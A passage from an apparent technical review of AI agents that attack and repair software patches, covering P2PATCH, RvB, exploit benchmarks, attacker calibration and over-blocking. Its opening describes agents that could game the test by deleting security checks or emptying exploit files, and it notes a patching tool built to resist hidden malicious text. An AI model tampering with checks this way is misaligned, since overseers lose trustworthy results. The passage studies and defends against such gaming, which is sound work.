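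An agent could invalidate the test by tampering with what the orchestrator runs. An attacker agent could delete a security check from the product's code and then exploit its absence, and a repair agent could pass by emptying the exploit file. Before each call to an agent, the orchestrator therefore saves a copy of the files that the agent must not change, and it undoes any changes to them afterwards. The protected files are all the product's source files for the attacker agent and the exploits for the repair agent. The orchestrator also removes any files or symbolic links that the repair agent has added among the exploits.

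Regression tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. A project's test runner may pick up an exploit file and report it as a failing test, and some tests fail at random. The orchestrator therefore attributes a failure to the patch only if a fresh comparison with the original program supports that.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The procedure resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, an established method for generating programs automatically. The aim there is to find a program *P* that meets a condition φ on every possible input *x*:

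∀*x* φ(*P*, *x*)

Searching for a program while checking every input would take too long, so the method alternates between two tasks:

- **Synthesis:** find a program that meets φ on every input in a short list *E*.
- **Verification:** look for any input on which that program violates φ. If there is one, add it to *E* and return to synthesis. If there is none, the program is correct.

In P2PATCH, the inputs are exploits, and φ(*P*, *x*) means that exploit *x* does no harm when run on program *P*. The repair agent does the synthesis, and the attacker agent does the verification.

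Formal synthesis can stop when a complete verifier establishes that no counterexample exists, whereas an attacker agent can only fail to find one within its budget. The condition is also less exact. In formal synthesis, φ is written in logic, while P2PATCH has only a prompt telling the attacker agent to stay with the same weakness and security boundary.

Other repair systems also work in loops, but their target remains the crash or exploit they started with. San2Patch explores different lines of reasoning, PatchAgent revises its work after failed tests, and LoopRepair ranks candidate patches and improves them. P2PATCH instead makes the target harder whenever the attacker agent succeeds.

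### How often the attacker agent succeeded

The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. Of the 101 runs, 99 reached the first attack. The attacker agent found 68 bypasses in 41 runs. Of those runs, 26 had one bypass, seven had two, four had three and four had four.

| Round | Runs attacked | Runs with a new bypass | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
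| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The rate doesn't fall, but the patches could still be improving every time. A run enters the next round only if the attacker agent has just succeeded, so by round three the runs with sound patches have left and the remaining ones probably involve the vulnerabilities that are hardest to close. The later groups are also tiny. Four successes in eight runs would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

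In the four runs where the attacker agent found a bypass in every round, the repair agent patched the last bypass. The attacker agent had no further turn, so it is unknown whether those patches would have stopped a fifth attack.

Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% an upper bound on how often the attacker agent found a distinct bypass, because the orchestrator rejects only exact repeats. One bypass might reach a second dangerous operation that the patch overlooked, and another might be the old attack in a different encoding. Both would show that the patch was too narrow, but only the first would reveal a new attack route. A bypass could also exploit a neighbouring flaw instead, which wouldn't count against the patch.

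The bound applies only to what this attacker agent found. A more capable attacker might have broken more of the patches.

### Did the patches improve?

To test whether the contest improves repairs, Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the finished patches with VulnRepairBench's held-out exploits. They compared three methods, all using Haiku in the same coding agent. The single pass gave the repair agent only the description of the flaw. An intermediate version added the attacker agent's first exploit, and the full version also added the attacks on the patch. The scores are macro coverage, with a zero wherever a method delivered no accepted patch.

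| Method | Fix-closed coverage, 101 vulnerabilities | Residual coverage, 40 vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.781 | 0.421 |
| With the first exploit | 0.809 | 0.471 |
| With the first exploit and the contest | 0.847 | 0.625 |

The full method did better on both measures, by more than chance would readily explain, but the differences come from few vulnerabilities. On fix-closed exploits, it did better than the single pass on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on three and the same on 81. Many tied because the single pass had already blocked every fix-closed exploit for 65 vulnerabilities, leaving no room for improvement. The full method did better on 17 of the other 36.

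The gain is larger on residual exploits, where repairs improved for 11 of 40 vulnerabilities and got worse for two. Fix-closed exploits often follow the route in the original report, so a repair agent working from that report tends to stop them anyway. Residual exploits use routes that the developers missed, and a search for gaps in the patch is more likely to reveal them.

The first round of attacks produced most of the improvement. Among the 39 vulnerabilities with residual exploits that had results for every setting, average residual coverage was 0.457 with no attacks on the patch, 0.556 after one round, 0.590 after two and 0.615 after three. The attacker found four more bypasses in the fourth round, but the average did not change.

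#### The first exploit and the contest

Iranmanesh and colleagues attribute the statistically detectable gain to the contest. On fix-closed exploits, adding the contest raised the score for ten vulnerabilities and lowered it for none. If the contest made no difference, each of those ten scores would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the probability of all ten moving in the same direction would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. On residual exploits, seven scores rose and none fell. Adding the first exploit raised ten fix-closed scores and lowered three, which could easily happen by chance.

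The first exploit looks weaker partly because the scoring counts every run that delivered no patch against it. In two of the three such runs, the attacker agent never produced a working exploit, and in the third, the human reviewers rejected the patch. The single pass had full fix-closed coverage on two of these three vulnerabilities, so losing them lowered coverage by 2/101, or about 0.020. Without that loss, the first exploit would have added about 0.047 to fix-closed coverage, slightly more than the 0.038 from the contest. A system that fell back on the single-pass patch whenever the full procedure failed could avoid this loss. On residual exploits, the contest contributes more whether or not the failed runs are counted.

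P2PATCH did deliver a patch for the third vulnerability whose result got worse, CVE-2018-17297, a zip slip flaw in the Java library hutool. Without an exploit, the repair agent followed the whole description and fixed several routes, and its patch blocked four of the five fix-closed exploits. When given an exploit for one route, the agent fixed that route, and its patch blocked only one of the five. The contest should have corrected this, but the attacker agent found no bypass, so the repair agent had no reason to widen the patch. A concrete exploit can make a repair too narrow, and the contest corrects that only if the attacker agent finds a bypass.

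#### Bypasses that didn't change the score

The attacker agent found bypasses in 41 runs, but the contest raised the scores of at most 17 vulnerabilities, counting both kinds of exploit. In at least 24 runs, repairing the bypasses changed neither score. In some of these runs, the patch may already have blocked every held-out exploit, so the scores could not reflect a real improvement. In others, the bypass may have been a re-encoding from which the repair agent learned little.

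Some patches also remained poor after the contest. For a flaw in the Java library commons-io, the attacker agent found one bypass, but the final patch blocked none of the four fix-closed exploits. For a flaw in CXF, a framework for web services, the agent found a bypass in each of the four rounds, and the final patch still blocked only one of the two fix-closed exploits. For a path traversal flaw in the web framework Spark, however, the single-pass patch stopped none of the five held-out exploits, while P2PATCH's patch stopped all five after the agent had found two bypasses.

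#### What the improvement cost

P2PATCH cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single pass, which adds up to $165 more over the whole benchmark. Patches for 24 vulnerabilities did better against at least one kind of held-out exploit, and patches for at least three did worse. An extra dollar or two per vulnerability is small compared with the cost of an incomplete security fix, but a project that repairs thousands of minor bugs might use the contest only for the serious ones.

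The experiment doesn't show whether the same money would have done as much without an attacker. No version of the system spent it on, for example, several independent patches or a long review by the repair agent. Results elsewhere suggest that extra effort alone achieves little. On PatchBench, a fivefold increase in the spending limit raised Codex's success rate by only about two percentage points. Heldt and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol either structured instructions for reviewing its own repair or a general request to review it. The scores were the same in eight of nine matched pairs, and the structured review did better in the other. Nine pairs are too few to be conclusive, and every agent in the comparison did some review.

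### Other models in both roles

Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the full procedure with three more models. "Runs with a bypass" is the number of runs in which the attacker agent got past at least one patch.

| Model | Accepted repairs, of 101 | Runs with a bypass | Fix-closed coverage | Residual coverage | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 0.921 | 0.795 | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 0.847 | 0.625 | $2.09 |
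| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 0.821 | 0.608 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 0.594 | 0.400 | $0.16 |

All four models found bypasses in their own patches, so the weakness isn't limited to Haiku. It's less clear whether the contest improved the other three models' repairs, because the researchers ran the single pass only with Haiku. GLM 5.2 might have scored almost as well without an attacker. Newer and larger models may also leave fewer gaps, or find more of the gaps they leave.

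The bypass rates can't be used to rank the models' patches. GLM 5.2 had the most bypasses but also the best final patches. Each model attacked its own work, so a low rate can mean either that the patches were good or the attacker was weak. To find out which, someone would have to run the same attacker against every model's first patch.

GPT-5.6-luna left 35 vulnerabilities unrepaired, 26 of them because human reviewers rejected its finished patch for damage such as lost features or weakened security checks. Those patches had passed the automatic checks, including any attacks made on them, so the contest didn't remove the need for human review here. The 66 patches that passed review blocked an average of 91% of the fix-closed exploits.

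### Rescoring other repair systems

The held-out exploits can score any patch, so Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran them against patches from three published repair systems. All three systems used Haiku, and each comparison covers only the C and C++ vulnerabilities that both systems attempted.

| System | Vulnerabilities compared | Its fix-closed coverage | P2PATCH's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
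| San2Patch | 33 | 0.608 | 0.922 |
| LoopRepair | 39 | 0.325 | 0.930 |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 0.836 | 0.929 |

LoopRepair's results show how much a system's own test can overstate its success. It reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities after checking each against a single crashing input. Of the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could score, only ten had a patch that blocked every fix-closed exploit. Residual coverage was between 0.10 and 0.18 for all three systems, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for P2PATCH, though these figures come from only six to 11 vulnerabilities.

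The contest can explain little of this difference. The single pass, which has no attacker, scored 0.857 on the benchmark's 41 C and C++ vulnerabilities, compared with 0.913 for P2PATCH. Most of LoopRepair's deficit therefore probably comes from its design and from the ten vulnerabilities for which it produced no patch. The systems also started from different information. San2Patch, for example, worked from a crashing input, while P2PATCH had a trace through the code.

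### The RvB experiment

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, earlier contest. The name stands for red team versus blue team, the security terms for attackers and defenders. For the contest, the researchers selected ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management system written in PHP.

The red agent probes the running application, plans an attack and carries it out. If the attack succeeds, the agent writes a report that names the vulnerable file, quotes the faulty code, explains the cause and describes how to repeat the attack. The blue agent uses the report to find the fault, edits the source code and restarts the application. The system then checks whether the attack still works, and the blue agent can retry up to three times. Both agents used Gemini 3.0 Flash.

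The contest ran for at most five rounds. It ended early if neither agent produced anything new, if the repair step failed, or if the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same for three rounds. The researchers reset the agents after each round, so only the changed application carried over.

A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked. RvB's success rate reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth. The baseline was a group of cooperating repair agents with no attacker, credited with every vulnerability the group fixed in any round. RvB started below this baseline and overtook it in the third round.

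The biggest difference was in how often the application broke. In up to 60% of test cases, the baseline stopped the attack but broke the application, for example by deleting an essential file. RvB had no such cases. It also used 18% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers usually bill, because the repair agent spent less effort searching for the problem.

Better information, rather than the contest itself, could explain these results. The blue agent learned from the red agent's report which file to edit and why, whereas the baseline agents had to work that out. Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to the precision of these reports. A report from an ordinary bug finder might have helped just as much. The P2PATCH comparison controls for this better, since its single pass received the same description of the flaw as the full system.

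The sample is also only ten vulnerabilities, so one more failure would have lowered the 90% to 80%. All ten are in one application, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of software. Huang and colleagues report a running total of unique successful attacks, which can never fall, yet they take its rise from five to seven over the rounds as a sign that the attacker was improving.

Their theory has a similar weakness. They describe the attacker as holding beliefs *b*ₖ about the defence in round *k*, and they measure its uncertainty by the entropy *H*(*b*ₖ), which is highest when all possibilities seem equally likely. They conclude that this uncertainty never increases:

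*H*(*b*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *H*(*b*ₖ)

New evidence reduces entropy on average, but a single unexpected result can raise it. An attacker that is 90% sure which of two filters a patch uses has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a result then makes the two filters seem equally likely to it, the entropy rises to one bit. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that each round of a contest leaves the attacker better informed.

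### An attacker that almost always won

The contest that Heldt and colleagues ran produced a much more lopsided result. Its five software environments included real vulnerabilities that had no public fix at the time, so the agents could not look up a published answer, though the models' training data may still have contained related material. GPT-5.6 Sol played both attacker and defender. The attacker saw each patch and, where there was one, the original exploit, while the defender saw the attacker's exploits. Both sides kept their memory between rounds.

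In 117 rounds, the defender changed the source code and the attacker then responded. The attacker won 115 of them. The attacker could win by bypassing the patch, but also won if the patch failed to build or broke a feature, so the 98% win rate isn't a bypass rate. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the defender's patch had stopped the original exploit. The attacker read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack.

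Many of the other defeats may have been failures to repair anything. In separate tasks, seven agent systems repaired the same environments without an opponent, and the average repair score was zero in two of the five environments and 0.08 in a third. A defender that can't fix a flaw will lose to any attacker. Each round also continues from the previous one, so one persistent mistake could account for many losses.

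Heldt and colleagues made a narrower measurement that is easier to compare with P2PATCH. They examined 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working and at least one other exploit was tried on the same version of the code. Another exploit worked in 92 of them, or 18%. Because the intervals include half-finished repairs and came from a limited number of sessions, this isn't a failure rate for finished patches. But the result does show the same problem in software that the models probably hadn't seen repaired.

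The study didn't compare these patches with patches written without an attacker, so it can't show whether the contest helped. It does suggest that the contest can improve repairs only if the repair agent can use a bypass to write a better patch. Otherwise, more attacks only confirm that the program is still vulnerable.

A model's skill at attacking can differ considerably from its skill at repairing. On 209 known memory errors, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 167 working exploits and 120 successful repairs, while GPT-5.3-Codex produced 161 exploits and 175 repairs. P2PATCH and RvB each used one model for both roles, but a team could use a different model for each role.

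### What Google and Anthropic describe

Google's repair agent, CodeMender, checks its patches in several ways before anyone sees them. It uses fuzzing, program analysis, constraint solvers and differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). A separate language model also compares the old and new code and sends the patch back if it finds changes that might break something.

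That critic checks whether the program still behaves as before, while an attacker agent tries to show that the vulnerability remains. Popa and Flynn mention no agent that writes new exploits against a finished patch. At the time of the announcement in October 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it, and 72 fixes had gone into open-source projects in six months. Google may have changed the system since then.

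Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* recommends that developers verify and prioritise findings before patching them. Anthropic also publishes an open-source example of an automated pipeline that surveys C and C++ code, finds memory errors, verifies and reports them, and then writes patches. For the interactive version of the patching stage, Anthropic's *patch* has Claude save proposed changes in a separate folder. Claude has no command for applying them, so malicious text hidden in a project can't trick it into using one. A person has to review and apply each change.

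Both companies say a person makes the final decision. An attacker agent could run before that review and give the reviewer either a working bypass or a record of what it had tried. Shellphish came close to this in the DARPA final by fuzzing its own patches, although a fuzzer can't read a patch and reason about the mistake in it.

### Improving a patch and scoring it

An attacker agent's bypass can help improve a patch or score it, but not both for the same patch. Suppose the attacker breaks patch *P*₁ with exploit *e*₁, and the repair agent then writes *P*₂ to stop it. The exploit is a fair test of *P*₁ because the repair agent hadn't seen it when it wrote that patch. But the repair agent wrote *P*₂ specifically to block *e*₁, so its success against that exploit is weak evidence that the vulnerability is closed.

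P2PATCH's two main results therefore describe different patches. The 41% bypass rate is for patches that had passed the usual kind of test, before the repair agent learned of any bypass. The coverage of 0.847 measures the output of the whole procedure, using exploits that the procedure had not used. Nearly all of the 98 accepted patches would have received a perfect score on the exploits in the growing list, because a patch had to block those exploits to be accepted. On the held-out exploits, the same 98 patches average about 0.87.

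RvB doesn't make this separation for code. The same red agent supplied both the reports that guided the repairs and the attacks that tested them, so the 90% partly measures how well the blue agent blocked that particular agent's attacks. In another experiment in the same paper, the blue agent wrote rules to block harmful requests to a chatbot, and Huang and colleagues tested the finished rules on unseen requests from four outside collections. An equivalent test for the PHP application would have used exploits from another source.

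To score patches with an attacker agent, an evaluator would freeze each patch and then start a new attacker with no memory of the repair. Every patch would face the same attacker with the same budget, and the repair agent would learn nothing until scoring was over. The attacker should preferably be a different model from the attacker used during repair. A second copy of the same model may overlook the same routes, and the repair agent has already closed the routes this model tends to find.

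None of the three studies scored its finished patches this way. P2PATCH used exploits people wrote in advance, which makes the scores easy to repeat and gives every method the same test. But the writers could not know what mistakes the models' patches would contain. A patch with an unforeseen flaw can block every prepared exploit, and a new attacker that reads the patch has a better chance of finding that flaw.

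## What does it show when the attacker finds no way around a patch?

A failed search makes it more likely that a patch is complete, but how much more depends on how often the attacker finds a bypass when one exists. In P2PATCH's main experiment, 94 accepted patches survived their last attack, but about a fifth of them failed against at least one fix-closed exploit that people had written in advance.

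That share follows from figures that Iranmanesh and colleagues report separately. Of the 98 accepted patches, 76 blocked every fix-closed exploit and 22 did not. Four runs ended with a successful attack, and at least one of those is among the 22. So in 18 to 21 of the other 94 runs, the attacker agent found nothing more even though a working exploit existed, unless a later change made to pass the regression tests reopened the vulnerability. In Jolokia, a Java tool for managing applications over the web, the attacker agent found no bypass, but two of the six fix-closed exploits still worked.

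One reason may be that P2PATCH stops searching after the first failed attack on a patch. An exploit that times out also counts as a failed attack, so "no bypass found" can mean that the attacker never ran a proper test.

### What a failed search is worth

Let *p* be the probability that a patch is incomplete before anyone attacks it, and let *d* be the probability that one attempt finds a bypass if there is one. If attempts are independent, *n* of them miss an existing bypass with probability *m* = (1 − *d*)ⁿ. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the patch is incomplete is:

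P(incomplete | nothing found) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 of 100 patches are incomplete and the attacker makes four attempts on each patch. With *d* = 0.3, *m* = 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so the attacker misses an existing bypass about 24% of the time. It exposes about 30 of the incomplete patches and misses about 10. The 60 complete patches also survive, so about 10 of the 70 survivors, or 14%, are incomplete.

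The result depends heavily on the starting probability that the patch is incomplete. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. Starting from 7%, the same unsuccessful search would lower the probability to about 2%. A patch from a reliable source is therefore less likely to be incomplete after such a search than one from a repair agent that often leaves gaps.

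Real attempts usually share a model, a prompt and a set of tools, so they are not independent, and whatever defeated the first attempt will probably defeat the next. Suppose that half of all bypasses are fairly easy, with a 60% chance of discovery per attempt, and that this attacker can never find the other half. The average chance of discovery on a first attempt is still 30%.

| Attempts | Missed, if all bypasses are equally hard | Survivors that are incomplete | Missed, if half can never be found | Survivors that are incomplete |
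|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 32% | 70% | 32% |
| 4 | 24% | 14% | 51% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 50% | 25% |

In the second case, attempts five through ten add almost nothing. Difficulty does vary widely in practice, and an average detection rate hides this variation. On CyberGym, where agents reproduce known vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 55% of tasks whose reference exploit was shorter than ten bytes, but on only 10% to 15% of those whose exploit was 100 bytes or longer.

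### Calibrating the attacker

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system misses in real software, which is why Lbath and colleagues grade systems by the share of their reported results that are correct. Measuring misses requires patches with a known gap. Official fixes that developers later corrected are a natural source:

1. Collect pairs of fixes, with an exploit that works after the first fix and fails after the second.
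2. Give the attacker the version with the first fix, using the same information, tools and budget as in the real evaluation.
3. Record how often it finds a working bypass. This is its detection rate.
4. Run it on the version with the second fix too. A reported bypass there is probably a false alarm, although the second fix may also have a gap.

For plexus-utils, the attacker would first try to get around the 2016 prefix check, and then the 2025 check with the added slash. VulnRepairBench has 14 gaps that developers later closed. These could serve as a calibration set, though 14 cases would give only a rough estimate of an attacker's detection rate. If an attacker found seven, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 77%. Even finding all 14 would be compatible with a true rate of 77%.

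The rate could also be too high for new patches. A model may remember the second fix from its training, and the known gaps are all ones that somebody managed to find. Human developers wrote the first fixes, and their mistakes may differ from a model's. Evaluators could supplement the historical cases with a larger number of new ones by removing one necessary condition from each of many complete patches, though these planted gaps may be easier to spot than natural ones.

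A detection rate applies only to the setup that produced it. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate on a 300-task subset of CyberGym from 7.7% to 22.0% by changing its reasoning setting from minimal to high. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the vulnerabilities from a description, and 17.1% when it also had the crash trace, the official fix and the fixed code.

An agent's tools can matter more than its model. On the 203 CyberGym vulnerabilities that Desai and colleagues used, PAGENT with DeepSeek V3.2 reproduced 130. An agent running GPT-5 reproduced 56, even though it had a written description and crash trace that PAGENT lacked. Removing PAGENT's feedback on which code each input had reached cut its successes by roughly 42%.

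A score from an attacker agent is therefore hard to interpret without these details:

- the exact model version, reasoning setting and tools
- the limits on time, steps, money and number of attempts
- what the attacker could see, such as the patch or the original exploit
- its detection and false-alarm rates on the calibration set, for each type of vulnerability

Even current benchmarks for repair agents fall short of this. Le and colleagues assessed five of them on nine factors that affect reliability, including documented time limits and budgets, and none met all nine.

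### How well models find exploits now

GPT-5 reached 22% on CyberGym, and newer models have done far better. Anthropic reports 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected partners in April 2026. Differences in the agents' tools and budgets may account for part of the increase.

The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, and in February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

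Newer benchmarks require more than a crash. *ExploitGym* (2026), which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym, gives an agent a PoV for one of 898 real vulnerabilities and tests whether it can build a working attack. ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Successfully Exploit Real-World Vulnerabilities in ExploitGym Benchmark* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports results on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of what the target ran in 21 cases and GPT-5.5 in two. Mythos Preview had occasional human hints.

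CyberGym is more relevant to scoring patches, because a crash is enough to show that a memory error remains. But its agents attack unpatched code and know which vulnerability to look for. Bypassing a patch may be harder, because the patch blocks the obvious attack, or easier, because the attacker can use the patch to work out where to look. None of these scores can be used as *d* in the formula.

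Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes two problems that also apply to calibration. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name, although one was much stronger than the other. Scores on some benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that they didn't show the stronger version's lead over GPT-5.5. A calibration set needs to include bypasses that the current attacker misses in order to measure improvement in the next one.

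#### Old scores and stronger attackers

A failed search becomes weaker evidence for a patch as attackers improve, while a working bypass remains valid evidence against it. In the earlier illustration, 40 of the 100 patches are incomplete. An attacker with *d* = 0.3 breaks about 30 of them in four attempts, and a stronger one with *d* = 0.6 breaks about 39. The bypass rate therefore rises from about 30% to 39%, even though the patches are the same.

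A new repair model's patches may have a higher bypass rate than an older model's, even if they are better, because they were tested against a stronger attacker. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by storing every patch and running the new attacker on the old patches too. They could also keep using the old attacker for comparison, as long as its provider still offers that model version.

### Shared blind spots

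A model that writes a path check without handling sibling directories may also fail to try them when it attacks the check. If so, its searches will miss the gaps its patches tend to leave, and calibrating on other people's mistakes will overstate how often it detects its own.

All four models in the P2PATCH experiments broke some of their own patches, so a model can find at least some of the flaws it leaves in a patch. This may be because reading a finished check is a different task from writing one. But P2PATCH, RvB and the contest by Heldt and colleagues all used the same model for patching and attacking, so they can't show how many more bypasses a different model would have found.

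A direct test would give every model's patches to every attacker, with the same budget throughout. If models broke their own patches less often than the overall strength of the attackers and patches predicts, that would be evidence that a model misses the same flaws when attacking as when patching.

CyberGym provides indirect evidence about mixing attackers. Wang and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities that at least one member of a group reproduced. The last column shows the expected result for the group if its members' successes had been independent, calculated from their individual success rates.

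| Group | Best member alone | Whole group | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agent programs, all with GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 18.4% | 29% |
| Eleven models, all in the same agent program | 17.9% | 27.2% | 49% |

Both groups did much better than their best member, so the members' successes only partly overlap. The groups also did much worse than independent attackers would have, because some vulnerabilities were hard for every member. Part of the gain may come from having more attempts. The experiment did not compare the groups with four runs of the best agent, which would have cost about as much as one run of each agent.

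The overlap between two attackers' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both missed. In a separate search of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, including four of the same ones. GPT-4.1 therefore found 4/22 of GPT-5's vulnerabilities. If the searches were independent, it would have found about the same share of all discoverable vulnerabilities, which implies a total of 7 × 22/4 ≈ 39. The two models found 25 between them, so about 14 were missed by both. The true number is probably higher, because two models that find the same easy flaws overlap more than independent searchers would.

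Fuzzers fail for different reasons than language models do. A fuzzer can run thousands of inputs that no one would think to write, but it can't work out what a check was meant to enforce. People can work that out, and they may also know how users configure the software. People wrote the exploits that broke about a fifth of P2PATCH's surviving patches, but they had time to study each vulnerability and its official fix, and the attacker agent never saw that fix.

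### False alarms

A false alarm is a reported bypass of a patch that did close the vulnerability. The most common cause may be an exploit for a different flaw. Most of the crashes that CyberGym's agents caused in patched programs probably came from different flaws, so a crash alone doesn't show that the patch failed.

False alarms matter more as patches improve. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker exposes 76% of incomplete patches and wrongly reports a bypass for 5% of complete ones. If 40 of 100 patches are incomplete, the attacker produces about 30 real alarms and three false ones. If only five are incomplete, it produces about four real alarms and five false ones, so counting every alarm would give more than twice as many bad patches as the attacker really found.

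A broken harness can make a patch look better or worse than it is. A program that rejects every input looks fixed, and a file left behind by an earlier attack can make a blocked attack look successful. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) guards against the first error with a positive control, an authorised action that must succeed in the same run. If the control fails, the verdict is inconclusive. To prevent the second error, the harness gives each run a new random token and counts an effect only if the token matches.

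Garware then tested the harness for the main case in 14 scenarios, 12 of them with deliberate faults such as a missing entry point or a crashed process. The harness gave the expected verdict in all 14. A drawback of the method is that a failed control also cancels a violation that the harness did observe.

An attacker can also create the conditions its exploit needs. P2PATCH undoes changes to the product's source code, but an exploit might turn on an unsafe setting or plant a file where an outsider couldn't. Langroid, a framework for building language-model agents, has a trusted mode with fewer restrictions on the expressions it evaluates. Garware found that an attack worked in this mode on two older releases, but he did not count the earlier fixes as incomplete because they were meant to protect the default mode. Before the search begins, an evaluator has to state which settings and privileges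 the attacker may assume.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Authorisation errors let someone do what the rules should forbid. The program runs normally, so a sanitizer reports nothing. A test for these errors needs a statement of who may do what, an attempt by someone without permission, and a permitted attempt as a control.

Garware's main example is PraisonAI, another agent framework, which should load code from local files as a tool only if the operator has allowed it. The developers' first fix added that check in two places but missed a third, a function that lets a template override a tool. In version 4.6.31, the original exploit failed, but harmless test code that Garware planted still ran through the third route. Version 4.6.32 closed that route. He found it by reading the source for other places where the same rule should apply. His test called the functions directly, so it did not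 reproduce a complete attack from outside.

Web applications have similar gaps. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2023 flaw in Apache InLong, a data-integration system. A related path, `forceDelete`, stayed vulnerable until the maintainers fixed it in June 2026. Some patches that language models wrote for the original flaw also happened to protect this path, though the models weren't told to inspect it.

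An attacker that watches only for crashes would detect none of these gaps, however well it does on CyberGym, which covers only memory errors. A search that found nothing would therefore leave the probability of an incomplete patch unchanged.

### Formal verification as an alternative

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated property for every input within the proof's scope. Iranmanesh and colleagues state explicitly that their claim for P2PATCH is based on testing and that they offer no such proof.

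GraphicsMagick reads five bytes of a loop chunk, at positions 0 to 4. If the chunk has length *L*, the property is that every position read is less than *L*. The official fix allows the reads only when *L* ≥ 5, so the property always holds. This argument covers every file that reaches those reads, whereas an attacker could only try one file after another.

Most code is harder to reason about, because loops, pointers and parallel operations can make a proof take a lot of computation or prevent the tool from finishing it. Some tools simplify the problem by checking only a limited number of loop repetitions, so an attack that needs more repetitions remains possible. A failed proof doesn't show that a bypass exists, because the tool may be unable to complete the argument.

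The property can also be wrong. For plexus-utils, it should be that every extracted file stays inside the target directory. If someone defines "inside" as having a path that begins with the target's path, the faulty 2016 check meets the definition and the proof succeeds. Even with the right definition, the proof relies on assumptions about the file system. If another process can replace a directory with a symbolic link after the check but before the write, the file may still be written outside the target directory.

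Proof is therefore most useful where the rule is precise and the relevant code is small, as when checking the bounds of a single buffer. For authorisation, someone first has to write down the permissions correctly, and the proof has to cover every route that uses them. A proof about the two places that PraisonAI's developers fixed would not have covered the third. An attacker agent can still look for such omissions, and a bypass it finds may show that the property being proved, or an assumption behind the proof, was wrong.

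## How does a score avoid rewarding patches that break the program?

A patch that makes the program reject every input would get full marks on any set of held-out exploits, and no attacker agent could get around it, but the program would be useless. Over-blocking is a milder version of the same problem, in which a patch stops the attack but also refuses legitimate input or removes a feature.

If a score counts only exploits, a patch can't lose points for blocking legitimate input, and a stronger attacker makes the problem worse. A repair agent that isn't sure whether a certain kind of input is dangerous has reason to refuse it, because the attacker may turn accepted input into a bypass, while refusing it can't lower the score. For plexus-utils, the safest patch by this measure would refuse any archive entry with `..` in its name. That would block `../target_EVIL/f`, but it would also block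 `docs/../readme.txt`, which stays inside the target directory, and `notes..txt`, which is an ordinary file name.

### Existing tests, before and after the patch

Regression tests are the easiest check for over-blocking to add because the project already has them. The harness should run them on both the original and the patched program, so that it doesn't count tests that were already failing against the patch. A test that passes before the patch and fails after it suggests that the patch broke something. Before each run, the harness should restore the original test files, because a repair agent may have edited or deleted some. Le and colleagues found this risk in four of the benchmarks they surveyed, including PatchAgent's.

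Tests like these catch some bad patches. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the vulnerable functions for 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. They ran an exploit against each patch, then unit tests for the affected code. The models produced 478 patches that stopped the exploit, but 66 of these (14%) failed the unit tests. DeepSeek-V3 had 12 failures among its 53 patches that stopped the exploit, which dropped it from second place to a tie for fourth.

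The 14% may understate the damage. Most of the exploits in this benchmark came from public tests, often tests developers committed with their fixes. Such a test can also check for correct behaviour, so some patches that broke a feature may have failed at the exploit step.

### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

Even a large test suite can miss over-blocking. PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which can be a mix of numbers and numeric strings. The call `range(9.9, '0')` used to crash PHP.

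The function assigns each argument a type number, which is 5 for a floating-point number and 6 for a string. A single quoted digit such as `'0'` gets 7, because it could mean either a character or a number. If either argument has a type number of 6 or more, PHP may have to treat both as text. It first looks for mixed pairs, which it should handle as numbers, by adding the two type numbers:

```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
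```

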